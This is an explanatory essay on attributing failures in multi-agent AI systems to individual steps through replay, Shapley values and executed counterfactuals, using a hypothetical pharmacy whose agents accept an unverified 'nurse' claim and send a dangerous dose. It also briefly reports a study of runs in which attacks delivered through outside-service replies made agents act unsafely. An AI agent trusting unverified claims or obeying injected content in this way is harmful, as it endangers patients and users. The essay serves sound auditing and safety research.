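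Suppose the pharmacy replaces its assistant with a team of four agents, and a dangerous dose goes out after four steps. A front-desk agent greets the user. A records agent notes, without checking, that the user is a nurse. A drafting agent writes an exact dose, and a sending agent sends it. The records agent makes this mistake half the time. The drafting agent writes a dangerous dose 60 per cent of the time after reading the false note and never otherwise. The sending agent always sends what it receives.

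| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a dangerous dose | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greeting | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. False note | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Exact dose | 60% | −40 points |
| 4. Sending | 100% | 0 |

The greeting has no influence on the dose, but redrawing it appears to prevent as many overdoses as redrawing the note. This is because the run restarts from the greeting, so the records agent and the drafting agent also run again and may behave well this time. The size of the effect therefore can't show which step caused the overdose.

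Shah solves this by identifying the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. Redoing a decision after that step no longer rescues the run. In this example, the point of commitment is step 3, the exact dose.

The Who&When convention names step 2 instead. If the records agent had noted that the user's claim was unverified, the drafting agent would not have written the dose. The greeting came earlier but contained no error to correct.

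Both answers are useful, but for different repairs. The pharmacy can use the earliest error to fix its licence checks, and the point of commitment to fix a drafting agent that trusts a note too much. An investigator who reports only "the step that caused the failure" doesn't tell readers which of the two they chose.

The result of the latest-step rule also depends on how many times the investigator repeats the run. Suppose the sending agent refuses a dangerous dose 5 per cent of the time. In 20 repetitions it would refuse about once, and the confidence interval for its effect would probably include zero. In 1,000 repetitions it would refuse about 50 times, and the blame would fall on step 4, even though the sending agent has very little influence on the outcome.

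Reporting the whole table avoids both problems. With nothing held fixed, 30 per cent of runs end in a dangerous dose. Holding the greeting fixed leaves the rate at 30 per cent, also holding the false note fixed raises it to 60 per cent, and adding the exact dose raises it to 100 per cent. The greeting and the sending add nothing, the note adds 30 percentage points, and the dose adds 40. These are marginal contributions for only one ordering of the steps, the order in which they happened.

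### When two steps fail together

For failures that need several bad steps, Shah also estimates Shapley values. The value of a set of steps is the probability of a bad outcome when those steps keep their recorded actions and the agents resample their actions at all other steps.

Shah tested this on a synthetic model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. The estimated values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

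That total implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The exact value for each step is ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455, so the estimates are close. Redrawing one step at a time gives effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, which together far exceed the total. The latest-step rule would select only the second step, although the two contributed equally.

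The estimator recovers a known answer in the test, but the test doesn't measure how well the method works on real agents, whose steps influence one another in ways nobody has written down. Shah reports no accuracy on Who&When, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

### Effects that pass through other agents

Redrawing a step measures its total effect, including the effect of other agents' responses. An agent-specific effect is the part that passes through the responses of one or more chosen agents. Separating this part from the total helps an investigator decide whether to fix the first agent's action or the other agents' responses to it.

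Suppose two parts of the pharmacy's system read the note about the user. The drafting agent writes a dangerous dose 60 per cent of the time if the note says "nurse" and 20 per cent if it says "unverified". A software check then releases all of these doses if the note says "nurse" and half of them if it says "unverified".

| What the drafting agent reads | What the check reads | Dangerous doses released |
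|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Unverified | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Nurse | Unverified | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Unverified | Nurse | 0.2 × 1 = 20% |
| Nurse | Nurse | 0.6 × 1 = 60% |

The false note's total effect is 50 percentage points. To isolate the part that passes through the drafting agent, the investigator gives that agent the false note and gives the check the true one. The rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, so the agent-specific effect is 20 points. The route through the check adds 10 points on its own, and the other 20 come from an interaction between the two routes. If the investigator instead starts with both reading the false note and corrects only what the drafting agent reads, the rate falls by 40 points, because the correction also removes the interaction.

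These figures are averages over many runs. Splitting the effect within a single run is harder, because a fair comparison needs the same random outcomes in both versions. Shah notes that this is difficult once the agents' conversations have diverged, and leaves direct effects for later work.

An error can change the world as well as the log. If an agent deletes a file, an investigator can replay the run with the deletion removed from the messages that later agents see, but the file will still be missing. The replay then measures only the effect of the later agents knowing about the deletion. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the deletion.

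### The case for running the counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history from a transcript alone. A transcript shows that an error and a failure occurred in the same run, but the failure might have happened without the error. They ask investigators to restore the system to a point mid-run, change only the part of the history thought to matter, and let the agent continue.

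Many methods define causes counterfactually without intervening on the run. For example, Liao and colleagues' "counterfactual verification" asks a language model whether a correction would have made the run succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would count the answer as a prediction unless the investigator had validated the method against real interventions.

Their own attempt to learn from finished runs shows how labels can mislead. They examined 9,199 runs in which an attack had made an agent act unsafely. The attack had arrived in a reply from an outside service in 84.9 per cent of these runs, but 84.6 per cent of the test scenarios delivered it that way, so the high share is not evidence that such replies are especially dangerous. After they adjusted for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so they could not tell from the data whether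 the route mattered.

They describe an experiment that shows what an intervention can add. Researchers changed whether a wrong claim appeared to come from a model's own reasoning or from a user, a tool or the model's memory, without changing a character of the claim itself. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading a single transcript could not have measured how much the source mattered.

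### Whether a restored run is faithful

An executed counterfactual is reliable only if the run's earlier state is restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration at 24 points in simulated tasks, using a scripted agent with no language model. The agent's tools failed at random, 5 per cent of the time in one test and 20 per cent in the other. At each point, they restored five copies from identical snapshots and compared them with the uninterrupted run.

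| Points where the runs differed | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies compared with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same comparison after restoring the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A stream of random numbers determined when a tool would fail. The snapshots recorded the state of the task but not the position in the stream, so all the copies restarted from the same wrong position. They matched one another but encountered different tool failures from the live run. An investigator who checked only that the copies matched would have wrongly concluded that the replay was faithful.

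This matters most when the question is what would have happened in this particular run, because the same tool failures must then recur. Estimating how often a step leads to harm requires only the right distribution of failures, which is all that Shah's main method needs. The final results also matched the live run at all 24 points, even without the correct random stream, because the scripted agent retried tools that failed. Nobody has yet measured whether such differences in tool failures change what a language model does.

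Pakhomov and Nijkamp nevertheless reasonably ask investigators to report how often an unedited replay matches the live run. They found no such figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed. Shah proposes a similar measure, the rate at which replayed actions match the recorded ones, but gives no figure. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, where the same request can produce different answers even at the setting that should remove randomness. Shah did observe exact replay with a model running alone on a local machine.

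### When reading the log is enough

Reading a log takes far less computation than replaying the run. Deng and colleagues' method makes about nine model calls per failed run, while replaying a 30-step run 50 times from every step would take 50 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) = 23,250 agent steps. Replay also needs safe substitutes for any tool that sends messages or moves money, since otherwise it could issue a real refund 50 times.

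An engineer who wants a repair can often start with a diagnosis that takes little computation, even if such diagnoses often identify the wrong step, because the engineer can test whether the repair works. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual analysis, depending on the model and the initial instructions.

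The case for replay is stronger when a finding will determine who pays or who takes the blame. Even the better methods for reading logs currently misidentify the step in about half of the runs on Who&When, which is too unreliable to hold a supplier liable for its agent's action.

Investigators can combine the two approaches by using a judge to choose which steps to replay. On 85 runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the labelled step first 36 per cent of the time and in its top five 78 per cent of the time. Replaying five steps of a 30-step run 50 times each would take at most 7,000 agent steps, less than a third of what replaying all 30 would take. But the judge may leave out the step that caused the failure, so it would never be tested.

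### An audit of the pharmacy's agents

An auditor who only read the log would probably name the records agent's false note as the earliest error. The auditor would not learn how often the drafting agent resists such a note, because the log covers only one run, in which it didn't. An auditor who replayed the run would report the rate of dangerous doses after redrawing each step, the number of repetitions, and how closely unedited replays matched the original run.

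Either audit could miss the rules behind the agents' decisions. If an instruction like rule D tells the drafting agent to give exact doses, it stays in force every time the agent decides again, so the auditor would attribute the overdose to the drafting step however many times they replayed the run. To find out whether the instruction was a cause, the auditor would have to replay the run without it.
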